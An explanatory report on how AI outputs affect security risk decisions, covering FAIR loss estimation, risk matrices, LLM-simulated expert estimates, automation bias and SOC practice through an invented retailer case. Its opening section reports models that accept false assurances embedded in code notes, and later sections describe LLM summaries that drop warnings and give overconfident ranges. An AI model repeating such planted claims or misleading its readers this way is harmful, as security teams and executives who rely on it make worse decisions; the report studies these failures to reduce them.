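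The model could check both. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to verify each claim separately, it rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. This resembles how analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial missed attacks that an AI agent had cleared.

The pattern varied between models. Alibaba's qwen-plus disputed false assurances more often than false alarms. False assurances didn't reduce its accuracy at first, but they lowered it by 11 percentage points on a later set of code. Moonshot AI's kimi-k2.6 labeled most code vulnerable regardless of the notes, so neither kind of false note had much effect.

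Liu and Gao then tried several ways to make the models more careful. The table shows the share of vulnerabilities that the models found despite false assurances.

| Change | Model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present assurances as claims to verify | deepseek-chat, original code | 64% | 82% |
| The same change | deepseek-chat, new code | 38% | 45% (not significant) |
| Check each claim separately and show which ones failed | deepseek-chat, new code | 54% | 66% |
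| The same change | qwen-plus, new code | 78% | 84% (not significant) |

Rewording the notes stopped looking like the best solution when the researchers tried it on new code. A company that tests many prompts on the same few examples can easily overestimate one in the same way. Checking the notes separately was more reliable, and it didn't reduce deepseek-chat's accuracy when the notes were true. Showing the model which claims had failed worked better than silently removing them. Printing the line of code that contradicted a false note had no effect.

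The researchers wrote false notes that a model could disprove by reading the code it was given. Real tools make mistakes that are harder to detect, so the effect in practice could be larger. However, most of the models ran without extended reasoning, and the study covered only short code samples in two programming languages.

### How a false assurance loses its source

Suppose the retailer's engineers install a fix for vulnerability B, the flaw in the order system's web server, but forget to restart the server. The old, vulnerable version is still running, but the scanner reads only the version number of the installed files, so it reports that the fixed version is installed.

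| Stage | Wording |
|---|---|
| Scanner | "Vulnerability B: fixed version installed." |
| LLM's rating | "The web server is no longer vulnerable to B. Risk: 1 out of 10." |
| Ranking | B drops to the bottom of the list. |
| Executive briefing | "An AI review found no urgent vulnerabilities in the order system." |

The scanner's statement is true, but the LLM's version of it is false. The briefing then mentions the AI review but not the scanner. A director who later learns that the company also uses a scanner may think two tools independently reached the same conclusion, when the LLM only repeated the scanner's report.

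Suppose 10 out of every 100 such scanner reports are misleading. If the LLM repeats them all, the executives receive 10 false assurances. If a separate check catches three quarters of the misleading reports, two or three remain. The check needs evidence that the scanner didn't use. Here, the LLM could compare the time of the repair with the time of the server's last restart, if someone gave it both records.

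The tool could also store the source of each claim with the rating and include it in the briefing: "The scanner reports that the patch is installed, but we haven't confirmed that the server is using it." The CISO would then know to ask an engineer whether the server has been restarted.

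## How business impact is estimated

To judge whether a $200,000 repair is worth the price, a CISO needs an estimate in money, not a rating.

### How often and how much

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) splits the estimate into loss event frequency, which is how many times a year a particular kind of loss happens, and loss magnitude, which is how much each loss costs.

*average annual loss = loss event frequency × average loss magnitude*

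*loss event frequency = threat event frequency × vulnerability*

A threat event is an attempt to cause harm. In FAIR, "vulnerability" means the probability that an attempt leads to a loss, not a flaw in software. If intruders try stolen passwords on the retailer's systems twice a year and one attempt in ten succeeds, the retailer can expect 0.2 losses a year, or one every five years.

Loss magnitude also has two parts. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (Hossain and Calboreanu, 2026) counts downtime and the cost of containing the attack as primary loss, and legal liability, fines and damage to reputation as secondary loss. Secondary losses depend on how other people react, so they often arrive later and are harder to predict. If no customer data left the retailer's network, most of them may never happen. Nobody knows whether any did, so the staff's range has to cover both possibilities, which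 is partly why it is so wide.

FAIR defines these quantities but doesn't supply their values. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (Peters and Eian, 2026) points out that FAIR has no complete procedure for collecting an organisation's data or choosing probability distributions. In practice, people often estimate the ranges from experience.

### From a range to an average

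The retailer's staff are 90% confident that the loss from an intruder who stays inside would be between $0.5m and $20m. To calculate an average from this range, someone has to assume how likely the different amounts are. A common choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. It has no negative values and allows for a few losses much larger than the rest.

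About 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre. If *L* and *U* are the ends of the 90% range, the formulas are:

*μ = (ln L + ln U) ÷ 2*

*σ = (ln U − ln L) ÷ (2 × 1.645)*

*median = e^μ*

*mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)*

With L = 0.5 and U = 20 (in millions of dollars), μ is about 1.15 and σ about 1.12. The median loss is about $3.2m and the mean about $5.9m. A few very large losses raise the mean, so about 71% of losses would be smaller than it.

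Raising the upper end of the range from $20m to $40m increases the median to about $4.5m, but it almost doubles the mean, to about $10.9m. The staff probably have little evidence for choosing $20m over $40m, because few of them will have seen a loss of either size.

If the retailer suffers one such loss every five years, the average annual loss is about $1.2m with the original range and $2.2m with the wider one. A repair that costs $1.5m a year and prevents all of these losses would look too expensive in the first case and worthwhile in the second. (Whether to close the order system tonight is a separate question, because it also depends on how likely it is that an attacker is inside now.)

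The choice of distribution matters too. Hossain and Calboreanu use a PERT distribution, which needs a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum:

*mean = (minimum + 4 × most likely + maximum) ÷ 6*

A PERT distribution with a minimum loss of $0.5m, a most likely loss of $2m and a maximum of $20m has a mean of about $4.8m. It never produces a loss above its maximum, so a person who enters "the worst case I can imagine" as the maximum rules out anything worse. The lognormal distribution leaves a 5% chance of a loss above $20m.

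### Simulating thousands of years

An average annual loss of $1.2m could mislead a finance director, because the retailer would almost never lose that amount. Most years would have no such loss, and a few would be very expensive. A Monte Carlo simulation shows this spread by using random numbers to generate thousands of possible years:

1. The program draws the number of losses in a year from a distribution with an average of 0.2.
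2. For each loss, it draws a random number *z* from a standard bell curve and calculates the cost as e^(1.15 + 1.12*z*).
3. It adds up the year's costs.
4. It repeats these steps, often 10,000 times.
5. It sorts the years by total cost and counts how many exceed each amount.

The first four years might look like this:

| Simulated year | Losses | *z* | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | | $0 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.5 | $1.8m |
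| 3 | 0 | | $0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.2 | $12.1m |

A graph of the final counts is called a loss exceedance curve. The horizontal axis shows amounts of money, and the height of the curve shows the chance that a year's losses will exceed each amount. The next table gives some points on the retailer's curve, calculated directly from the formulas. The calculation ignores the small chance that two losses in one year add up to more than the amount shown.

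| Loss in a year | Chance with a range of $0.5m to $20m | Chance with a range of $0.5m to $40m |
|---|---|---|
| Any loss | 18% | 18% |
| More than $1m | 16% | 16% |
| More than $5m | 7% | 9% |
| More than $10m | 3% | 5% |
| More than $20m | 1% | 3% |

The curve helps with decisions that an average can't settle. If the retailer's insurance pays for losses up to $10m, for example, the directors can see that the chance of a larger loss is 3% to 5% each year and decide whether to buy more cover.

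A simulation's result can look more certain than it is. With 10,000 simulated years, random variation changes the retailer's average annual loss by only about $0.1m in either direction, but moving the upper end of the range from $20m to $40m changes it by about $1m. Simulating a million years would make the result more stable but no more accurate, because the range would still be uncertain.

### The argument over risk matrices

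Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of calculating losses. The matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other, and each risk's cell determines its colour or rating. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites the UK's National Risk Register, which uses a matrix to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyber attacks.

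Louis Anthony Cox made the best-known case against these grids in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Cox argued that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. A matrix can also give the same rating to very different risks, or a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

Suppose a risk matrix defines a "medium" likelihood as between 10% and 50% a year and a "medium" impact as between $1m and $10m. A risk that is medium on both gets a medium rating, and one with a low likelihood and a medium impact gets a low rating.

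| Risk | Likelihood in a year | Impact | Average annual loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9% | $9m | $0.81m | Low |
| Q | 11% | $1.1m | $0.12m | Medium |
| R | 49% | $9.5m | $4.66m | Medium |

Q and R have the same rating, although R costs about 38 times as much on average. P has a lower rating than Q but costs almost seven times as much. Cox showed that risk matrices can do worse than random choice when frequent risks tend to be small and rare ones large. Many cyber risks fit this pattern, since companies have minor incidents often and disastrous ones rarely.

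The retailer's intrusion also does not clearly belong in one cell. The staff's range implies a 15% chance of an impact below $1m, a 70% chance of one between $1m and $10m, and a 15% chance of a higher one. An analyst who marks it "medium" hides the part of the range that could threaten the business.

Defenders of matrices can reply that the figures in a FAIR model are often guesses as well, and that dollar amounts make those guesses look more reliable than they are. Touzet and colleagues accept that precise numerical methods aren't always feasible or appropriate. A matrix is also quick to make, and directors can read it without training. If an organisation has 200 risks and wants to pick 20 for closer study, a rough sort may be enough.

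These are good reasons to use a matrix for a first sort, but they don't answer Cox's objection to using one to decide how much to spend. A guess written as a range also has an advantage over one written as a colour, because people can calculate how much it affects the result and later compare it with what happened. An organisation that prefers a matrix can keep some of this advantage by defining each band in money and probability and recording the range behind each rating.

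### What language models contribute

An LLM can help at several points in this process. The table gives examples from the retailer's case.

| Task | What the LLM might produce | What someone should check |
|---|---|---|
| Draft scenarios | "An intruder uses the service account to copy customer data" | Whether it missed a likely scenario or counted one twice |
| Find comparable losses | Costs that other retailers reported after attacks | Whether the figures are real and cover the same kinds of cost |
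| Propose ranges | "$0.5m to $20m" | Whether the range is wide enough |
| Explain results | "There is a 3% chance of losing more than $10m in a year" | Whether the explanation keeps the time period and the assumptions |

The simulation itself doesn't need an LLM. Ordinary software does the arithmetic faster and gets the same answer from the same random numbers.

Proposing ranges is the most consequential of these tasks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how the research organisation SaferAI uses LLMs for this. SaferAI models how much AI could increase the damage from cyber attacks, and each risk model needs dozens of estimates. The LLM first analyses the technical problem, then proposes the lowest and highest plausible values. It then checks whether it has been too confident or too cautious and considers what its estimate would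 mean in practice. The LLM does this separately as five simulated experts with different backgrounds, and the researchers average the results.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* compares these LLM-simulated experts with nine human experts on ransomware attacks against small companies. The simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human experts' by no more than 15%, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack were often lower, by as much as 70%. Together, these gaps meant that the estimated increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times as large with the human experts' figures as with the simulated experts'.

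If an LLM's estimate of the retailer's average loss were 70% too low, it would be about $1.8m instead of $5.9m. But the study can't show whether the LLM's estimates were too low, because nobody knows the true values and the human estimates may have been too high.

### When the model answers a different question

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 and found the cause of one gap. The briefing stated that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay give $550,000 on average. The question was about the amount paid. Four of the five simulated experts on each panel instead started from the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing:

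*0.30 × $550,000 = $165,000*

When the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. Claude's estimates started close to that median and rose to 1.7 times as much in the scenario with the most capable AI.

This kind of mistake is easy to miss in a FAIR model, which multiplies frequency by magnitude. If an LLM has already included the 30% payment rate in the magnitude and the software multiplies by it again, the average falls to $49,500. Lorenz and Fritz found the error by reading the simulated experts' reasoning, so the error would be much harder to spot in a tool that keeps only the final number.

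People can catch bad estimates when they know the subject and can see the reasoning. Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they gave to a cybersecurity expert, along with the explanations, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the study tested only one expert, who had been asked to review the numbers.

### Ranges that are too narrow

A model's 90% ranges are calibrated if they contain the true value about 90% of the time. Researchers can test this only on questions with known answers.

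*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) asked small LLMs to estimate quantities such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The models' 99% confidence ranges contained the answer only about 65% of the time. Newer and larger models do better. *QuantSightBench* (2026) tested numerical forecasts by models that could search for information. The 90% ranges from the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, contained the true value 79.1% of the time, compared with 75.3% for GPT-5.4.

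A shortfall from 90% to 79% has a large effect on the average loss. Suppose an LLM gave the retailer a range of $0.5m to $20m and called it a 90% range, but it was really a 79% range with equal chances of a miss on either side. The 1.645 in the formula would fall to about 1.26, and the mean would rise from $5.9m to about $9.3m, while the median would stay at $3.2m.

Lorenz and Fritz found a similar weakness in a test closer to security. They asked panels of experts simulated by LLMs to predict how often AI agents would succeed at hacking tasks. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 for a simple average of the other agents' results. But the simulated experts' "plausible" ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test. The LLMs made good central estimates but were poor at judging how far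 off those estimates might be. This weakness matters when estimating losses because the upper end of the range has the most influence on the mean.

A CISO who wants to know how uncertain an estimate is would learn more by asking several models separately than by adding simulated experts played by the same model. In the ransomware study, the estimates of two experts played by the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round, and by only 0.5 after they had seen a summary of each other's views. When two different models played the same expert, their estimates still differed by 4.4 points.

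Epstein and colleagues corrected the ranges with a method called conformal prediction. They compared a model's ranges with known answers, measured how far outside the ranges the answers fell, and widened new ranges enough to reach the stated confidence. This worked well on their questions, but a company would need a good number of past losses similar to the one it wants to estimate, and most companies don't have them.

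*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how useful an LLM's estimates are. Six models were asked to describe averages, such as the funding of a certain type of company, as probability distributions. Their estimates were about as informative as five real data points, and a model's confidence only weakly predicted its accuracy. Combining o4-mini's estimate with five real data points was more accurate than using the data alone in about 70% of cases. The study used older models and covered salaries, company funding and health, but the results suggest treating an LLM's range as a starting point and updating it with any data the company can find on real losses.

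These studies show that LLMs can come close to human experts on some probabilities, and that the ranges LLMs give tend to be too narrow. None of the studies compared an LLM's estimate of a loss with what a real cyber attack cost, so they don't show whether an LLM can estimate the cost of an intrusion at a retailer.

Murray and colleagues also warn that their method probably underestimates risks with a few extreme losses. Their experts' ranges reflect uncertainty about the average loss, while individual losses vary far more. Anyone who asks an LLM for a range should therefore specify whether it is for the average loss or for individual losses.

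### Estimating frequency from machine records

Peters and Eian, of the Norwegian security company Mnemonic, use statistics instead of expert judgement to estimate incident frequency. Their framework, published in September 2026, estimates the probability that each computer will be involved in a security incident in the following week, based on records of its behaviour, exposure, known flaws and security controls.

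The model was tested on 12 weeks of data from 110,924 machines at 23 organisations. Each week, it learned from all earlier weeks and made predictions for the next one, so it couldn't use information from the future. Its average AUC, a measure of ranking quality, was 0.90. If someone randomly picked one machine that later had an incident and one that didn't, the model would give the first a higher probability 90% of the time.

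Accuracy was above 99.8%, but only 0.134% of the weekly records involved an incident, so always predicting "no incident" would score 99.87%. Peters and Eian also report consistently low calibration error, which matters more here because FAIR requires probabilities, not just a ranking.

The next step is to combine the machines. If the retailer has 400 servers, each with a 0.1% chance of an incident in a week, and the incidents are independent, the chance of at least one is:

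*1 − 0.999^400 ≈ 33%*

Incidents usually aren't independent, because an attacker who controls one machine can move to others. If each server's probability stayed at 0.1%, clustering would lower the chance of a week with any incident but raise the chance of a week with many incidents, which is the kind that shuts down an order system. Peters and Eian discuss ways to model these connections but leave that modeling, and the size of losses, to future work. A machine's involvement in an incident also doesn't mean that the company lost money. The framework could supply one input to a FAIR model, but it can't produce an impact estimate.

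### A simulation that can't fail

Hossain and Calboreanu apply FAIR to the 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts, in which attackers tricked the IT helpdesk over the phone. MGM shut down many of its systems, and they put its losses at over $100m. Their 10,000 simulations gave an average annual loss of $92.6m, with a 5% chance of a loss above $122m.

The result is close to the real loss because the inputs came from the real loss. The researchers set the most likely primary loss at $94m, within limits of $80m and $120m, and the most likely secondary loss at $15m, within limits of $5m and $40m. The PERT formula gives averages of $96m and $17.5m. They also assumed about 0.84 such losses a year. Multiplying these figures gives almost the same answer without a simulation:

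*0.84 × ($96m + $17.5m) ≈ $95m*

The paper lists "real world breach validation" among its contributions, but this test couldn't show whether the model can estimate a loss, because the inputs already contained the answer. A fair test would estimate the loss using only what was known before September 2023, then compare the estimate with the outcome. It would also need more than one incident, because a single estimate can be right by luck.

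The frequency is also doubtful. A rate of 0.84 a year means a loss of this size about every 14 months. This rate is an assumed number of attempts multiplied by 0.739, a figure calculated from the exploitability part of a CVSS score, although CVSS doesn't define exploitability as a probability.

### Why the real cost is hard to pin down

Even after an attack, a company may need a year or more to work out what it cost. In February 2024, ransomware hit Change Healthcare, a payment processor owned by UnitedHealth Group. In April, UnitedHealth expected the attack to cost $1.35bn to $1.6bn that year. By July, it expected $2.3bn to $2.45bn, and in January 2025 it reported about $3.1bn for 2024. The final figure was nearly twice the top of the first range, even though the company made that first estimate two months after the attack and had its own accounts to work from.

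In May 2025, a month after an attack stopped its online orders, the British retailer Marks and Spencer estimated that the disruption would reduce its annual operating profit by about £300m before insurance and savings. This estimate excluded the direct costs of the incident, which the company said it would report separately. In November, it put those costs at about £136m and reported £100m in insurance payments.

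The £136m and the £300m measure different things, so the first isn't a revision of the second. If the £300m estimate was right, the total would be about £436m before insurance and savings. An LLM searching for comparable losses could return any of these three numbers as "the cost of the attack", and the smallest is less than a third of the largest. Before the invented retailer used one to set the top of its range, someone would have to find out which costs it included, which period it covered, and whether the attacked company had already subtracted the insurance.

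## How an AI output changes the decision

To decide whether to close the order system tonight, the retailer's CISO has to combine the estimated loss with the chance that an attacker is still inside:

*close the system if probability × avoidable loss > cost of closing*

Dividing both sides by the avoidable loss gives the decision threshold, the probability above which acting costs less, on average, than waiting:

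*threshold = cost of closing ÷ avoidable loss*

Closing for a day costs $0.6m, and the staff's loss range has a mean of about $6m, so closing is the cheaper choice if the CISO thinks the chance that an attacker is inside is above about 10%. It is cheaper at 15%, for example, but not at 5%.

Using the median loss of $3.2m instead of the mean would raise the threshold to 19%, so the system would stay open at a 15% probability. The formula assumes that closing the system prevents the whole loss. If closing it prevented only half, the threshold would double from 10% to 20%. Because the rule uses averages, it treats one loss of $20m like twenty losses of $1m. A company that couldn't survive a $20m loss has a good reason to act at a lower probability.

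### How one sentence keeps the system open

Suppose the CISO initially puts the chance that data left at 15% because of the database read at 02:10 and the missing logs. The CISO then reads "There is no evidence that data left" in the executive summary and lowers the estimate to 5%.

| Chance that an attacker is inside | Expected loss if the system stays open | Cost of closing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
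| 15% | $0.9m | $0.6m | Close |
| 5% | $0.3m | $0.6m | Stay open |

The system stays open. If the chance of an attacker was 15%, the wording of the summary cost the retailer $0.3m in expected loss. The CISO would probably never find out, because there is no attacker in 85 of 100 such cases, and leaving the system open then looks like the right decision.

The estimate should fall from 15% to 5% only if the search would come back empty about 3.4 times as often when there is no attacker as when there is one. If the logs are missing, an empty search is not evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 15%. The sentence is also about a different question from the one the CISO has to decide, because an intruder who hasn't taken anything yet can still do so tomorrow.

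With the wider loss range, up to $40m, the mean loss is $10.9m and the threshold drops to about 5.5%. The CISO's 5% estimate is still just below that, so the system stays open, although an estimate of 6% would have closed it. The mistake now costs about $1m in expected loss.

An error in a summary therefore does the most harm when the CISO's estimate is already close to the threshold. A sentence that wrongly lowered the estimate from 60% to 30% would be a bigger error, but the retailer should close the system at either figure.

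### Two kinds of mistake

Automation bias is too much deference to an automated tool, and it leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. If a tool wrongly reported ransomware and the CISO closed the order system, the retailer would needlessly lose $0.6m. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the tool didn't flag it. If the summary omits the gap in the logs and the CISO doesn't ask about it, the retailer could lose $20m or more.

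*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review of automation in aviation, medicine and the military, which traced such mistakes to how people divide their attention. The paper also notes that the older research distinguishes relying on a tool from adopting its advice without checking. Analysts need to rely on the tool to some extent, because checking everything again saves no time.

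*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), tested how well 2,784 online workers checked AI suggestions in a task unrelated to security. Participants looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and decided whether the figure given with each table "according to the AI" was correct. The researchers wrote these suggestions themselves to control the errors. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

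Beck and colleagues required half the participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants rejected fewer suggestions than the others and let more errors through, which is the result the researchers emphasise. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their accuracy was slightly higher, 68% against 66%, although this advantage disappeared after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants. Neither figure is impressive, since a person who rejected every suggestion without looking would have scored 57%.

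Whether participants saw three wrong suggestions or three correct ones at the start made no clear difference to how they treated the rest. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% didn't clearly improve accuracy either, perhaps because it was so small.

The type of error mattered much more.

| Error in the suggestion | How often participants caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| A figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
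| A figure that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

People could catch the first two kinds of error by comparing the suggestion with the table, but they had to understand the rules to catch the third. The statement "There is no evidence that data left" is closer to the third kind, because every word matches the search result and the reader has to know what the search could have found to spot the problem.

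Participants with a favourable view of AI missed more errors and were less accurate than sceptics. However, more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, which favoured sceptical participants. With a tool that is usually right, the sceptics' habit of rejecting correct suggestions would reduce their accuracy more. The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many mistakes the AI's answers caused.

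### Do experts make the same mistakes?

Online workers may be easier to mislead than people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that five of the earlier studies that found automation bias used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake. Three studies in which experts did a realistic version of their own work found much weaker evidence of it, and four others with suitable experts found none.

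A weaker effect can still cause errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, and the researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of a 25% threshold. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts moved their estimate across the threshold to agree with the AI 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. The 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right, so the experts must have abandoned right answers more than 7% of the time when it was wrong.

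The retailer's CISO makes the same kind of mistake by lowering an estimate from 15% to 5%. A small change in a doctor's or CISO's estimate has no consequence unless it crosses the threshold that determines treatment or closure.

In Microsoft's phishing trial, security analysts missed almost half of the attacks that an AI agent had wrongly cleared. The trial measured only one task. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* proposes a broader experiment in which junior and senior analysts would sort alerts under time pressure, with and without an LLM. Researchers would vary whether the LLM gave reasons, sources or a confidence level.

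### How often AI misleads security teams

The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, surveyed 536 IT and security professionals whose organisations used AI or planned to. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 63% of practitioners saw significant shortcomings in how AI detected or responded to threats, up from 45% in 2025. Common complaints were false alarms, failure to recognise new threats, and confident output that was wrong. These results reflect practitioners' impressions and do not measure how often the tools are wrong.

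The survey also asked how many times in the past year an AI security tool had led the respondent's team in the wrong direction.

| Times in a year | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Never | 32% |
| 1 to 5 | 23% |
| 6 to 10 | 20% |
| 11 to 20 | 13% |
| More than 20 | 9% |

About two-thirds of the teams had been misled by the tools at least once, but nobody counted how often they used them, so the error rate is unknown. A team that asks an LLM fifty questions a day and is misled ten times a year might be very happy with it.

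The figures also leave out mistakes that nobody noticed. Errors of commission tend to be discovered when someone acts on the advice and finds no threat, but errors of omission may not be, and few organisations look for them. Only 25% of respondents tracked recall, here the share of real threats that the AI caught, while 45% tracked the time and money it saved.

Bromiley works for Prophet Security, and SANS Institute (2026) lists Google and Microsoft, which sell AI security tools, among the sponsors. These companies have little obvious reason to exaggerate how often AI fails. The increase from 45% to 63% doesn't mean the tools got worse. Use of AI in security rose from 50% to 78% over the same year, so more teams could run into its faults.

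When asked which decisions they would trust AI to make without a person, 49% of respondents chose classifying threats and 40% chose prioritising vulnerabilities. Only 30% chose confirming that a threat was real, which is the judgement the retailer's CISO needs most.

### What people delegate

Records of what analysts ask an LLM are more reliable evidence of how they use it than their opinions of it. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire put to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. In most of them, the analysts asked what a command or other technical data meant, or asked for help with wording. About 31% were about understanding commands. The analysts rarely asked the model to make an important decision for them.

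The set-up partly explains this. GPT-4 had no access to the company's systems or the internet, and analysts weren't allowed to give it confidential data, so it couldn't have investigated an incident by itself. The analysts had volunteered, and a few of them asked a large share of the questions. Current tools can search the logs themselves, which encourages people to delegate much more.

A model's explanation can also determine an analyst's decision. If an analyst asks what a command does and the model wrongly describes it as routine maintenance, the analyst will probably close the alert, with the model's description as the only reason.

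*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 892 Reddit posts about LLMs in security work, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Posters most often discussed using LLMs to support investigations and incident response, then for tasks such as scripting and writing reports. They mostly described LLMs as decision support and seldom let them carry out a response from start to finish. The researchers couldn't verify who the posters were, and only 14 posts came from the forum for CISOs.

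The limits on what an AI tool may decide can loosen without anyone intending it. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* draws on interviews with 25 SOC practitioners, including four CISOs, who rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks. One SOC manager described how people find that an LLM works well, then "skip the review, because it's easier", and keep skipping it until the LLM is making decisions that nobody assigned to it. Others attributed over-reliance to tiredness, heavy workloads and a weaker sense of personal responsibility when a decision is shared with a machine. A few admitted that they didn't always check the output.

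### Showing a confidence score

Some tools attach a probability to each alert. A score of 70% is useful for the decision rule only if about 70% of alerts with that score are real attacks and the person reading it knows the threshold for acting. For the retailer, a 15% chance of an attack is enough to justify closing the order system, but many people would probably assume that anything below 50% is safe to ignore.

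Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, tested three rules on a public collection of network traffic with known attacks. They assumed that a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm:

*threshold = 1 ÷ (1 + 10) ≈ 9.1%*

The retailer's formula would give 10% for the same ratio. The results differ because the retailer pays to close the system whether or not there is an attacker, while Chowdhury and Tanvir count the cost of escalating an alert only when the alert is false.

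In this test, a program simulated the analysts. It escalated or closed each alert according to a fixed rule, using scores from two detection models. For the third rule, the researchers first calibrated the scores, adjusting them to match how often such alerts had been real attacks.

| Rule | Missed attacks (logistic regression) | Missed attacks (random forest) | False alarms (logistic regression) | False alarms (random forest) |
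|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate at a score of 50% or more | 23,693 | 27,400 | 12,959 | 12,034 |
| Escalate at 70% or more | 32,490 | 27,509 | 9,285 | 7,681 |
| Escalate at a calibrated 9.1% or more | 2,286 | 77 | 20,396 | 18,007 |

The 70% rule represents analysts who see an uncalibrated score and act only when it looks high. Chowdhury and Tanvir conclude that displaying such scores significantly increases missed attacks, but the increase was 37% with one model and less than 1% with the other. They also chose the 70% figure themselves and didn't observe real analysts using it.

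The low threshold made a much larger difference. It came with an extra rule to escalate any alert with a very uncertain score, between 45% and 55%, but this rule couldn't have changed anything because those alerts were already above the 9.1% threshold. The researchers designed a trial with 40 students and practitioners but left it for future work. Their results therefore show that the choice of threshold matters a great deal, but not how people respond to a score on a screen.

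### What is different for an executive

These studies involved online workers, doctors, analysts and computer programs. Applying their findings to a CISO deciding whether to shut down a system is an inference, and there are reasons to expect both more and less automation bias.

A CISO is further from the evidence than an analyst, who can open the log to check a doubtful sentence. The CISO usually has to ask someone who is busy with the incident. Liu and Gao cite research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was much easier than doing the task alone, and other research in which explanations increased it. Checking whether data left the retailer's network would take almost as much work as the original search, so an explanation might make the CISO more confident without making the claim easier to check.

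Executives may also hear less about the tools' failures. In a separate part of the SANS survey, 50% of the 57 senior security leaders reported a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of practitioners. Bromiley treats this as a difference in perception, but the two groups may have worked for different organisations, and with only 57 leaders, chance could account for much of the gap.

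Time pressure is likely to make mistakes larger, though perhaps not more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts under time pressure gave up a right answer about as often as those without it, but their estimates ended up further from the truth. Likewise, a CISO in a hurry might accept a misleading summary no more often than usual, but might lower an estimate from 15% to 2% instead of to 5%.

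Each time someone condenses the material, they may drop a warning. If a note about missing logs has an 80% chance of making it through each of three steps: the first draft, the executive summary and the spoken briefing, it reaches the CISO about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%). Each person may also assume that someone earlier checked the facts.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* notes that an LLM's fluent explanations make its advice more credible to readers. The abbreviations and question marks in an analyst's rough note show that the work is unfinished, and readers lose those signs when an LLM turns the note into a well-written paragraph.

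However, CISOs have experience that online workers lack. The SOC practitioners thought that people with little expertise were the most likely to trust an LLM too much. A CISO may know that a particular service account never runs at 02:10, or that the logging system has failed before. That knowledge helps the CISO judge what is in the summary, but it helps less when the summary leaves something out.

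### The cost of ignoring a good tool

Distrusting a correct output can also be expensive. Suppose the CISO puts the chance of an attacker at 5%, and a tool correctly finds evidence that raises it to 15%. The CISO dismisses the evidence as another false alarm and keeps the system open. The expected cost of that mistake is $0.3m, the same as the cost of believing the misleading summary.

Some experiments suggest that people reject correct AI advice more often than they accept wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice. Because participants always received a recommendation, the experiment tested only errors of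 commission and can't show how often people miss what a tool doesn't mention.

People also reject correct advice when they don't understand it. In the emissions experiment, the AI's figure for one company was right, but participants had to know two ways to count emissions from electricity to see why. Only 21% judged the figure correctly.

False alarms are a common reason for giving up on a tool. A SOC manager interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* had an LLM that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible data theft because they were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night. Staff who see that warning every night will learn to ignore it, even when someone is stealing data.

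Most of the practitioners in those interviews wanted LLMs to lean towards false alarms, since a missed attack is worse. Chowdhury and Tanvir's threshold does that, but an alert right at 9.1% is a false alarm ten times out of eleven. A tool with the correct threshold can therefore look unreliable to its users, who may stop reading its alerts.

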